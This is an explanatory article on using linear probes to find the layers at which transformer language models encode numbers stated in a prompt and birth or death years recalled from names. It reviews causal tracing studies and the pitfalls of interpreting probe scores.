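# Where Numerical Facts Become Readable in a Transformer: Linear Probes on Stated and Recalled Values

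## Linear probes, layers and the two sources of a fact

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a frozen neural network to predict a quantity. For language models, the quantity can be a scalar fact, one whose answer is a single number, such as a person's birth year, a city's population or an element's atomic number. Researchers run text through the model, record the activations, and check how well a weighted sum of them predicts the true value. A language model processes its input in dozens of successive layers, so researchers can repeat the test at each layer to find where the value first becomes readable.

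That depth is interesting because a model can arrive at a number in different ways. It can take the number from the prompt, recall it from its weights (the parameters set by training), or work it out from other information. If these cases looked different across the layers, a probe could help to tell a remembered answer from an inferred one. Whether they do is much less clear than it first seems, largely because of how transformers and probes work.

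### Tokens, layers and the one-way rule

The transformer is the architecture behind today's language models. It first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). A person's name therefore often spans several tokens, which matters a good deal for probing. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training.

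From there the vectors go through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an older model that much of the early research used, has 48 of them; Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Each layer adds two things to each token's vector:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the hidden state, the transformer's vector for token i after layer ℓ. The term a is the output of the layer's attention block, and m is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Since layers only add to the vector, researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares the directions in this vector space to sliders that each stand for some property and that successive layers push up or down.

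Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. At each position it adds a weighted mix of information from other positions, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features when "baseball" appears earlier in the sentence. The MLP works on one token's vector at a time. In Beckmann's idealised example, once the vector points strongly in a direction for Michael Jordan, the MLP's weights add the directions for basketball and the Chicago Bulls.

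When a layer in these models computes a token's attention weights, it sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. A token's hidden state can therefore depend only on the token itself, the tokens before it and the model's weights. In the prompt "Marie Curie was born in the year", the hidden state at "Curie" would be the same if the sentence went on to her death or her Nobel Prizes instead. If a probe can read 1867 from that hidden state, the model has supplied the year before processing the words "was born in the year".

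Most experiments take hidden states from one of two positions. One is the last subject token, which is the final token of the entity's name, here the end of "Curie". The other is the final prompt token, here "year", which comes just before the answer. The model produces the answer from the hidden state at this position.

### Stated, recalled and worked out

An in-context fact is one that the prompt states, such as the year 1931 in "Ilse Varga was born in 1931. The birth year of Ilse Varga is". The woman is invented, so the year can only come from the prompt. A parametric fact is one that the prompt does not state and the model recalls from its weights, such as Marie Curie's birth year, 1867. An inferred quantity is a number that the model must compute because the prompt does not state it and the model has not stored it as a fact. For example, to complete "Tom is 34 and his sister is nine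 years older. His sister's age is", the model must add 9 to 34 to get 43.

For probing, the important difference between stated and recalled values is where they start. The digits of 1931 are in the embeddings of their own tokens before any layer has run, and the open question is when attention carries them to other positions. The link between Curie and 1867 is stored in the weights, even when the model is processing nothing about her. Beckmann calls this a standing disposition, which needs a trigger before it shows up in the activations. A probe reads only activations, so the recalled year must become readable at some layer.

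It is not always clear where a value comes from. Curie died at 66. Many web pages give that age, so a model may have stored it, but it could also work it out from her dates of birth and death, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

### The probe as a formula

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer, kept it from influencing the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, rarely rising from one layer to the next.

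For a number, the probe is a regression:

prediction = w · h + b

The vector h is the hidden state of the chosen token after the chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit w and b separately for each layer.

A linear probe is useful here because it has less room than a more powerful one to work out the fact itself. The name "Marie Curie" already fixes the year 1867, in the sense that a big enough lookup table could turn one into the other. Alain and Bengio make a related point from information theory. The activations of a later layer, taken together, never hold more information about the input than those of an earlier one, yet a linear classifier does better on the later layers because the information is better arranged. They illustrate the difference with a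 photograph of a lion and a hex dump of the same photograph. A powerful probe could do the rearranging on its own. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises the worry that a larger probe may "learn the task", in which case a high score is partly due to the probe.

It still has some. The hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter model commonly has 4,096 entries, and a researcher may have only a thousand people with known birth years. With more weights than examples, an ordinary regression can generally hit every training year exactly, and it could do so just as well if somebody had shuffled the years at random. Ridge regression deals with this by charging for large weights. It picks the w and b that minimise

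Σ (true value − prediction)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and researchers tune it on data kept apart from the fit. A direction that helps with only one or two people then costs more than it gains. Partial least squares (PLS) takes another way out: it first finds the few directions in activation space that covary most with the target and then regresses on those alone, an approach that has served for birth years.

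The usual score is R², the share of variance in the true values that the predictions explain on held-out data:

R² = 1 − Σ (true − predicted)² / Σ (true − mean)²

In an invented example, four test people were born in 1850, 1900, 1950 and 2000, and a probe predicts 1860, 1890, 1955 and 1985. The errors are 10, 10, 5 and 15 years, and their squares add up to 450. The squared distances of the true years from their mean, 1925, add up to 12,500. So R² = 1 − 450/12,500 = 0.964.

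The probe missed all four years, typically by about ten, despite this near-perfect score. The score depends heavily on how far apart the true values are. The same four errors, on people born in 1940, 1945, 1950 and 1955, would give an R² of 1 − 450/125 = −2.6, far worse than the zero a probe gets by guessing the mean every time. A high R² on a sample that spans several centuries may mean only that the probe can tell the centuries apart.

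### From a curve of scores to one depth

Suppose now, again as an invented case, that probes on a 32-layer model reach these held-out scores:

| Layer | R² |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.91 |

The emergence depth is the shallowest layer at which the score reaches 90% of its best value, expressed as a fraction of all layers. The best value here is 0.91, and 90% of it is 0.819. Layer 8 scores well below this threshold and layer 12 just above it, so the emergence depth is 12/32, or 0.375. Using a fraction allows comparison between models with different numbers of layers, such as 28 and 48.

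The emergence depth is useful but a bit fragile. If layer 12 had scored 0.81, the depth would have been 16/32. Because the probes cover only every fourth layer, the score could actually cross the threshold at layer 9, 10 or 11. The threshold is also relative to the best score. Even a probe that never scores above 0.30 has an emergence depth, at a layer where it explains barely a quarter of the variance, so the depth means little without the best score.

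Other definitions can give different depths for the same curve. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) define the belief point as the layer where a probe's average output on positive examples rises most in a single step. A steepest-rise rule would give layer 8 for the table.

### How a model recalls a fact

Most of the standard account of which layers do what when a model recalls a parametric fact goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they ran each prompt through GPT-2 XL under three conditions. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. They then repeated the corrupted run with a single hidden state restored to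 its clean value and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at the last subject token after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. Near the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

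Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the steps in between. For each of the same two models, they took about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple". They then blocked attention from the final prompt token to chosen parts of the prompt, over a window of layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. So information about the relation, such as ownership, reaches the final token first, and information about the subject follows.

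To identify that material, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state to see which tokens rank highest. They took the top fifty tokens and measured what share occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP blocks cut it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks cut it by less than 30%. At the final token, the answer was the top word in the output of an attention block in 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks.

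On this account, early and middle MLPs enrich the last subject token with many facts about the entity, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. Attention then carries the one relevant attribute to the final prompt token. If so, a probe for a recalled number should succeed at the name at a much earlier layer than at the end of the prompt, and the emergence depths at the two positions measure different events.

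Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is only an approximation, especially in early layers, and work on atomic numbers shows that it can disagree with a probe. Geva and colleagues' own data may reflect this limitation. Just before attention extracted the answer from the subject's state, the logit lens ranked it only about 1,000th on average, even though it was already available there. Also, answers like "Seattle" and "Apple" are words, and a birth year may not move through the model in the same way.

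A narrower study that did use probes fits the account. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied 1,500 athletes whose sport (baseball, basketball or American football) the model Pythia 2.8B could name. A probe at the final token of the athlete's name reached about 90% accuracy by layer 6 of 32 and levelled off around layer 8. Removing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards did little harm, which implies that the MLPs look up the sport. The probe also worked nearly as well when the model saw only the name, as one would expect if enrichment happens whether or not the prompt asks for the fact.

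*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) still treats the account as the canonical picture, but notes that recall seems to draw on several mechanisms whose effects add up. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) revises the account by showing that the enriched state at a name depends partly on earlier words in the prompt. The study tested facts that vary with time on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should yield Real Madrid, and the same prompt with 2020 should yield Juventus. When the researchers moved the hidden state at the last subject token from one year's run into the other's, the model's preference shifted towards the club of the transplanted year. A general representation of the year, taken from prompts about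 other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect.

Niwa and colleagues also found a direct route, in which the final token takes the year straight from the prompt from the middle layers onwards. The contributions of the two routes roughly add. The route through the name exists only when the year comes before the name, because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. They tested only English prompts with the year before the name. In a probing experiment, moving a stated number from before the name to after it changes what a probe at the name can find.

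### Three checks on a probing result

A regression with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so the people or cities in the test set must be absent from the training set. Splitting by prompt doesn't ensure this, because one sentence about Marie Curie could land in the training set and a reworded one in the test set. Even when no entity appears in both sets, the probe can exploit similarities between entities. If it has found a direction for early nuclear physicists, it can place an unseen physicist's birth year within a couple of decades, even if the model never stored that year.

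A first name can suggest when a person was born, and a surname can suggest a country. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's score with a baseline, either by fitting the same probe to the embeddings at layer 0, before any layer has run, or by measuring in some other way how well the name alone predicts the value. In the test by Geva and colleagues, the best single embedding in a subject's name already scored 19.3% on average in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, against nearly 50% in the upper layers. Using only the last token would make the baseline unfair, because at layer 0 the last token of "Michael Jordan" contains only "Jordan". According to Google DeepMind, the first two layers of Pythia mostly combine the parts of a name, so some of the early rise in a probe's score may come from combining them rather than from recall. Later layers can also improve a probe's score even when the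 network is untrained. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a network with random weights cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

A probe may read a value that the model does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limitations of probing in general, and Palit and colleagues recently demonstrated this one. When they removed internal features of Gemma-2-2B that feed a toxicity probe but not the model's next token, the probe's score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next token never changed. Removing features that feed only the next token changed it every time and moved the probe's score by less than one point. This separation is partly due to the design, because they selected features that feed one target and not the other. Removing the features that feed both lowered the probe's score and changed 38% of next tokens. With a truthfulness probe, the separation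 was weaker throughout.

For a number, the natural intervention is to shift the hidden state along w by the amount that should add, say, twenty years, and check whether the model's answer moves by about twenty. If it does, the model uses something that lies along that direction. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may also hold the value somewhere else. Interventions can also disagree with each other. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the restoration test of Meng and colleagues on a range of models and found that early attention blocks appeared to matter a great deal for recall in the Qwen family, unlike in GPT and most Llama models. But when they disabled the attention block with the most concentrated effect in a small Qwen model, the restored effect shrank by only 8%, while zeroing the output of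 several consecutive attention blocks caused a substantial drop. They suspect that information flows around a single blocked layer.

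## Numbers written in the prompt

Numbers written in the prompt, such as the 1931 in "Ilse Varga was born in 1931", are the easiest to probe for. A probe at the numeral, or at a token soon after it, generally succeeds in the earliest layers, as one would expect, since it only has to recover recent input. It is less obvious whether the probe has found the size of the number, its separate digits, its length, or just the identity of the token.

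### Errors on a logarithmic scale

Most probes for written numbers predict the logarithm of the number instead of the number itself. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2³ = 8, and that of 1,000,000 is about 19.9. A regression on raw numbers between ten and ten billion would depend almost entirely on the largest ones, because it minimises squared errors and a 1% error on ten billion is a hundred million.

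On a log scale, equal errors correspond to equal ratios between the predicted and true values. An error of 0.1 in log10 means the prediction is off by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26. A probe that is 0.1 too high would predict 1,260 for 1,000 and 1.26 million for a million. In base 2, an error of 0.1 is a factor of only 1.07, so readers need to know which base a paper uses to interpret its errors.

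### Addition problems, layer by layer

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, wrote 9,000 questions of the form "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", with 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits and both numbers the same length. They ran the questions through LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and at every layer fitted a ridge regression to predict log2 of each number. These models split numbers into single digits, so the last token of 123 is "3", and a probe there can read 123 only if attention has brought in the earlier digits.

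R² was high at every layer, starting with the first transformer block, and fell slightly in the late layers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Adding a digit makes a number about ten times as large, which is a step of 3.32 in log2. If every length from 2 to 10 digits is equally common, these steps alone produce a variance of about 73.6, while the variance among numbers of the same length is only about 0.7. A probe that reads nothing except the number of digits would therefore score

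R² = 73.6 / (73.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.99

A probe that detected only a number's length would predict about 475 for every three-digit number. In LLaMA-2-7B, the probe after the first block behaved rather like this, giving similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 of 32 the predictions were close to the true values, and by layer 30 they were noisy again. An emergence depth based on R² would be close to zero here, even though the probe mostly detects length at first and recovers the value itself only some layers later.

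To control for length, Zhu and colleagues drew a random number with the same number of digits for each question, left it out of the prompt, and trained probes to predict it. These probes had consistently larger errors than the probes for the real numbers, so the hidden states hold more information about the real numbers than their length. Before the second number appears in the prompt, a probe for it does no better than one for the random number, as the one-way rule requires.

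Even at the best layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number. This is a strict test that allows an error of only 0.014 in log2. A small neural network with 256 hidden units did no better than the linear probe. The data split also slightly favors short numbers. There are 1,000 two-digit questions but only 90 two-digit numbers, so nearly every two-digit number in the test set also occurs in the training set.

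### Changing the answer

A probe can also read each number at the tokens that follow it, up to the end of the prompt. To find out whether the model uses these values, Zhu and colleagues studied Mistral-7B, which could solve most four-digit additions. They ran a question with 9999 in place of the first number, then copied single hidden states from that run into the original one. In the example below, they did this at layer 8, one digit at a time.

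| Digit of 5678 replaced by a 9 | Model's answer | Sum that fits this answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

The last row matters most for probing. In the run with 9999, a probe at the final 9 can read the whole value, 9,999. When the researchers copied that hidden state into the run with 5678, the model calculated as if the number were 5679. The model therefore used the single digit at this token and made no visible use of the larger value. Copying hidden states at the words around the numbers had almost no effect, even though probes can read the numbers there too. The exception was the final prompt token, where copying had a large effect in the later layers.

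In a second test, they pushed the hidden state along w, the weight vector of the probe for the model's own answer, at six consecutive layers for every generated token. At layers 14 to 19, this made the model give a larger number 73% of the time. For 2936 + 3519, the answer changed from 6455 to 12515. The same push in the first six layers produced gibberish, and at layers 25 to 30 it left the answer unchanged.

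The researchers counted any larger number as a success, which is a weak criterion. They also tried a stricter test, shifting the hidden state along w by exactly the amount that should change the answer to a chosen number, but the model kept giving its original answer. They suspect that this shift moves the hidden state out of the region where the model can interpret it. So the model's answer depends on something along w, but nobody has shown that a shift along w can set the answer to a chosen number.

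### Two notations, and what the models answer

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, applied the same kind of probe to numbers in mixed notation. They made 11,200 pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, one in scientific notation and one written out, and tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the best layer of Mistral-7B, a single probe for both notations reached an R² above 0.998 and a median relative error of about 2.3%. This last figure comes from the median error in log2, which they convert back into a ratio:

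relative error = 2^(median log2 error) − 1

An error of 0.033 corresponds to a relative error of 2.3%. On numerals from scientific papers, the median error was about 0.25, or 19.06%. Half of those predictions were within about 19%, but the R² was only 0.51, which suggests that many of the others were much further off. Numbers in papers have many roles, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the model may keep them in different subspaces, which one linear probe can't cover. They also attribute the 2.3% to probes overfitting to one very specific prompt format. The 19.06% is probably the better guide to ordinary text.

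Probes could read a number's magnitude accurately only after several layers, and could compare the two numbers accurately only even later. For numerals in scientific notation, the best probes were near the top of the network. This may be because such a numeral ends with its exponent, and attention must first bring the coefficient, such as 5.7, to that token.

A linear classifier applied at the end of prompts such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" identified the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of test pairs, depending on the model. The models themselves answered correctly in only 50% to 70% of pairs. For Mistral-7B, the classifier's accuracy was 96.4% and the model's was 50%, which is chance. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

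When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the regression probes' outputs did no better than chance, but the classifier was much more accurate for four of the seven models. The classifier was therefore not simply comparing the magnitudes that the regression probes recover. Those four models apparently computed a comparison that their answers did not reflect.

However, the comparison between probe and model was uneven, because the probe was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs while the model was given one worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, which was the answer in that example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the order in the example, Llama-2-7B switched to the first. All the models improved when given up to five examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the training pairs raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, close to the probes'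 average of 96.4%. Adding the probe's error to the training objective raised it further, to 94.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which outsiders cannot probe, got 94.2% right from a single example, so low accuracy on this task is hardly a general limit of language models.

### Digits on a circle

Zhu et al. and Yuchi et al. both describe numbers as linearly encoded, meaning that a weighted sum of activations recovers log2 of the value. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, dispute that this is the main format. They first observed that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers incorrectly, its answer was usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model represented each value as a slightly noisy magnitude, we would expect errors of 1 or 2 to be much more common than errors of 100.

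They then trained a separate probe for each digit. The probe maps the hidden state linearly to two coordinates, and the target for digit d is a point on a circle:

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

The digits sit 36 degrees apart on a circle, with 9 next to 0. On 200 numbers held out from training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all layers from layer 3 up. In the best layer of Mistral 7B, they made no errors. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time.

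The last comparison is a little unfair because a circle with 2,000 positions needs far more precision than one with ten. The other bases are a better control, since the angles in base 9 or 11 are about as wide as in base 10, yet accuracy in those bases was 12% at most. Base 10 therefore seems to be special, although the probes cannot show that it is the only format.

The causal evidence is weaker. Levy and Geva rotated one digit halfway around its circle at layer 3, which should change 375 into 325, and asked the model for "375 + 0". The model gave the exact intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and roughly half of its answers were close to it. A comparable shift along a linear value direction succeeded less than 1% of the time.

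A linear probe fits a pure circle poorly. From only the two coordinates above, the best weighted sum explains about 63% of the variance in a digit. It predicts 3.5 for 0 and 5.5 for 9 because they are neighbours on the circle, and its errors are largest where the digits wrap around. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that in three-digit arithmetic, the hundreds digit of the result forms a circle in deeper layers, where linear probes perform poorly.

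A linear probe can read numbers much more easily from a half circle than from a full one. In layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, Levy and Geva found the numbers up to 999 along two half circles, one for numbers below 100 and the other for the rest. A linear probe can read a number's position along the diameter, and on an ideal, evenly filled half circle it would predict the number's value with an R² of about 0.99. It would still miss most exact values, much as the linear probes of Zhu and colleagues do.

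### Waves that stay the same across layers

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, generalise the circle to many waves. Their probe gives each number from 0 to 999 a pattern made of the values of several sine waves at that number. Some waves repeat every 10 numbers and others much more slowly, and the probe learns the frequency, height and starting point of each from data. To decode a number, it takes a set of linear readings from the hidden state, compares them with all 1,000 patterns, and picks the best match.

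They tested it on six models with numbers in recipes, legal dates, medical codes and word problems, and kept the numbers in the test set out of training. Accuracy exceeded 90% in most cases and was higher than that of the linear probes from earlier work. Most of the scores below 80% came from the first and last layers. A probe fitted to one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked well on the other middle layers, and probes for all six models worked well on a middle layer missing from their training data. If the code is this stable, a stated number is present almost from the start and stays, with no sharp depth at which it emerges.

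Two other findings affect how much to trust earlier work. First, probes that Štefánik and colleagues trained on synthetic arithmetic prompts did not transfer to natural text, while probes trained on natural text worked on both. Most of the evidence from Zhu and colleagues and from Yuchi and colleagues comes from synthetic prompts. Second, the representation of a number's last token also encodes the tokens before it. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe recovered the immediately preceding token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero five tokens back.

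A linear probe can use such a code in two ways. It can estimate a number's rough magnitude from the slowest waves, which rise or fall steadily over the range of interest. It can also add up waves of several periods. A weighted sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2 can reproduce a digit exactly, whereas waves of period 10 alone leave over a third of the digit's variance unexplained.

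Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that a wave pattern in the activations doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the digit, because the waves may not stand out from everything else in the vector. They looked for repeating patterns in number embeddings and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained several models of about 300 million parameters on identical data and used linear classifiers to predict a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, stayed at chance despite having a stronger peak at period 10, because numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other respects that the groups overlapped.

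### A compressed number line

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) argue that models represent numbers along a line on which larger numbers sit closer together. They gave models prompts that set random numbers equal to themselves, such as "12=12, 985=985, 7=7, 104=", where 104 is the number under study, and took the hidden state at the last equals sign. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no target values, to find the direction along which the hidden states vary most.

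The tested numbers clustered around powers of ten, which made it possible to measure how the gap grows from one power to the next. Each gap is ten times the last on an ordinary number line, a growth factor of 10, while all gaps are equal on a logarithmic line, a factor of 1. With PCA, the factor was between 0.54 and 1.33 in all six models, which is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. The order of the numbers was almost perfect in five of the models, but in Llama 3.1 8B the rank correlation was only 0.41.

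With partial least squares, which fits the direction to the true values, the factor ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that a supervised probe distorts the spacing. The probe has to match its targets, so it stretches the line towards the scale the researcher chose. Zhu and colleagues' success with log2 targets is compatible with a compressed line. The word "linearly" in their title refers to the weighted sum, not to even spacing.

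String length could be a confound here, too. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia 2.8B, the letter strings were nearly as well ordered as the numbers (0.89 against 0.94) and about as compressed (0.53 against 0.54), although the main direction explained only half as much of the variance. In GPT-2 Large, the letter strings were barely ordered.

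In the single-author preprint *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured distances between the hidden states of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Differences in log magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variation in these distances, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. A ridge probe had a perfect R² at every layer, but Cacioli points out that this is meaningless with 26 values and 4,096 weights. In early layers, pushing hidden states along the magnitude direction affected comparisons 4.1 times as much as random pushes did. In later layers, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, it affected them only 1.2 times as much.

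If the line is logarithmic, a weighted sum gives log x directly, and its errors in x are proportional to x. A probe for the raw value would do worse, with an R² of only about 0.75 on numbers spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, even if the line were perfectly logarithmic. Over a narrow range, the two scales are hard to tell apart. Log x is almost linear in x between 1800 and 2000, so probes for birth years provide little evidence about which scale the model uses.

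AlQuabeh and colleagues also probed numbers that the prompt did not contain. They asked two models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries, kept the entities that each model answered correctly, and fitted partial least squares probes at the question mark. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes ordered birth years well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 at the best layer (29 of 32). For populations, the best correlation was 0.63, at layer 9. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the correlations were 0.03 for birth years and 0.62 for populations.

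The gap between layer 29 and layer 5, where the same method worked best for written numbers in Llama-2-7B, doesn't establish that recalled numbers appear late. The models differ, and the best layer can be far above the emergence depth. The paper also describes no held-out set of people or places, and its population result, at layer 9, doesn't fit a pattern of recalled numbers appearing late.

### The value or just its token

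Whatever its format, a number in the prompt has an advantage over a recalled number because its tokens are in the input. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured how well a linear probe can identify the input token at a position from the hidden state there. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network. It partly recovered in later layers and then fell again near the end.

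For numbers, the early part of this curve is hard to interpret. Llama 3 has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, and Fu and colleagues found that probes on the embeddings of models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters can read a number's last digit almost perfectly. A probe on the token "375" can therefore succeed before any layer has run. This success shows that training has arranged the number embeddings in an orderly way, but not that the early layers have computed how large 375 is.

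Rizwan and colleagues tested ordinary text, so numerals may not follow the same curve through the middle layers. The results of Štefánik and colleagues suggest that numerals stay more readable there, although their probe chose among only 1,000 numbers rather than a whole vocabulary. Token identity also poorly explains the near-perfect probe at layer 10, because LLaMA-2 uses one-digit tokens and the last token identifies only the last digit.

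A better test is to write the number so that its token does not reveal it. Levy and Geva trained digit probes for Llama 3 8B only on numerals, then applied them to the words "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy peaked at 68.6% at layer 14, much later than layer 3, where the probes already read numerals accurately. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested probes across plain and scientific notation. Probes trained on one notation reached an R² of only 0.56 and 0.34 on the other, so much of what they had learned was specific to the notation rather than to magnitude.

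## Birth years recalled from a person's name

If a probe at the end of the name "Karl Popper" predicts 1902, the model has supplied the year, or something correlated with it, from its weights. Several teams have found that such probes predict birth and death years well. It is harder to tell whether the probes read the year itself or only the period in which the person lived.

### Years of death in Llama-2

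Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six datasets of names and titles and probed for the date or location of each. They ran every name through the model, usually with nothing else in the prompt, and took the hidden state at its last token. At each layer they fitted a ridge regression and scored it on held-out names. The scores below are from a layer 60% of the way through the network.

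| Dataset | Entries | Target | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
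| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |

For historical figures, the target was the year of death rather than birth, though the two differ by at most a lifetime. A small neural network with 256 hidden units did about as well as the linear probe, with an R² of 0.775 in the 7B model and 0.839 in the 70B model.

The scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so the emergence depth is at most about 0.5. The curve had a similar shape in the Pythia models, but their scores were lower. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that Pythia scored lower because it was trained on much less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion. Google DeepMind found a faster rise for athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B, with the rise ending around layer 8 of 32.

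Asking for the date before giving the name made little or no difference to the scores, which fits the account of enrichment at the name. But putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. Writing the names in capitals also lowered the scores, probably because it makes the names harder for the model to recognise.

An R² of 0.8 sounds like accurate dating, but these people died over a span of 3,000 years. Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most 350 people per decade, so 37,539 people must fill at least 107 decades. In the tightest possible arrangement they would fill 107 neighbouring decades evenly, and the standard deviation of their death years would be

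1,070 / √12 ≈ 309 years

The real standard deviation must be at least 309 years. The 7B probe left 21.5% of the variance unexplained, so its root-mean-square error was at least √0.215 × 309, or about 143 years. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 125 years for the 70B model. Large errors weigh heavily in this measure, so the typical error may have been much smaller.

Now compare this with a predictor that receives each person's century and always guesses the midpoint. Its errors would have a variance of about 100²/12, or 833, which gives

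R² ≈ 1 − 833 / 309² ≈ 0.99

The probes scored well below this, so they did not even place everyone in the right century. On this dataset, R² is very weak evidence of whether a model has stored the exact year.

### Leaving out a whole century

The order of the centuries could also come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model had a separate on/off feature for each century and nothing showing that the 17th comes before the 18th. A regression could give each feature the right number as its weight, and its predictions would look like a timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this problem for countries, where a probe could turn country membership into a map.

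To test this, they trained probes on people from all but one century, then applied them to people from the missing century. If the model had only a separate feature for each century, the probe would have learned no weight for the missing century's feature. They measured proximity error, the share of entities that the probe places closer to a person's true date than it places that person. Random guessing gives 0.5. In Llama-2-7B, the error was 0.129 when the probe's training data included the century and 0.133 when it did not. In the 70B model, it rose from 0.115 to 0.119.

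The probes for places did much worse at this. Holding out whole countries raised the error in the 7B model from 0.071 to 0.170. The probe usually placed a held-out country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates.

The result for centuries makes it unlikely that the model has a separate feature for each century. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the holdout tests as only weak evidence, because the model could have overlapping features that don't follow the boundaries of the blocks. A feature for the Renaissance, for example, would help place people from the 16th century when that century is held out.

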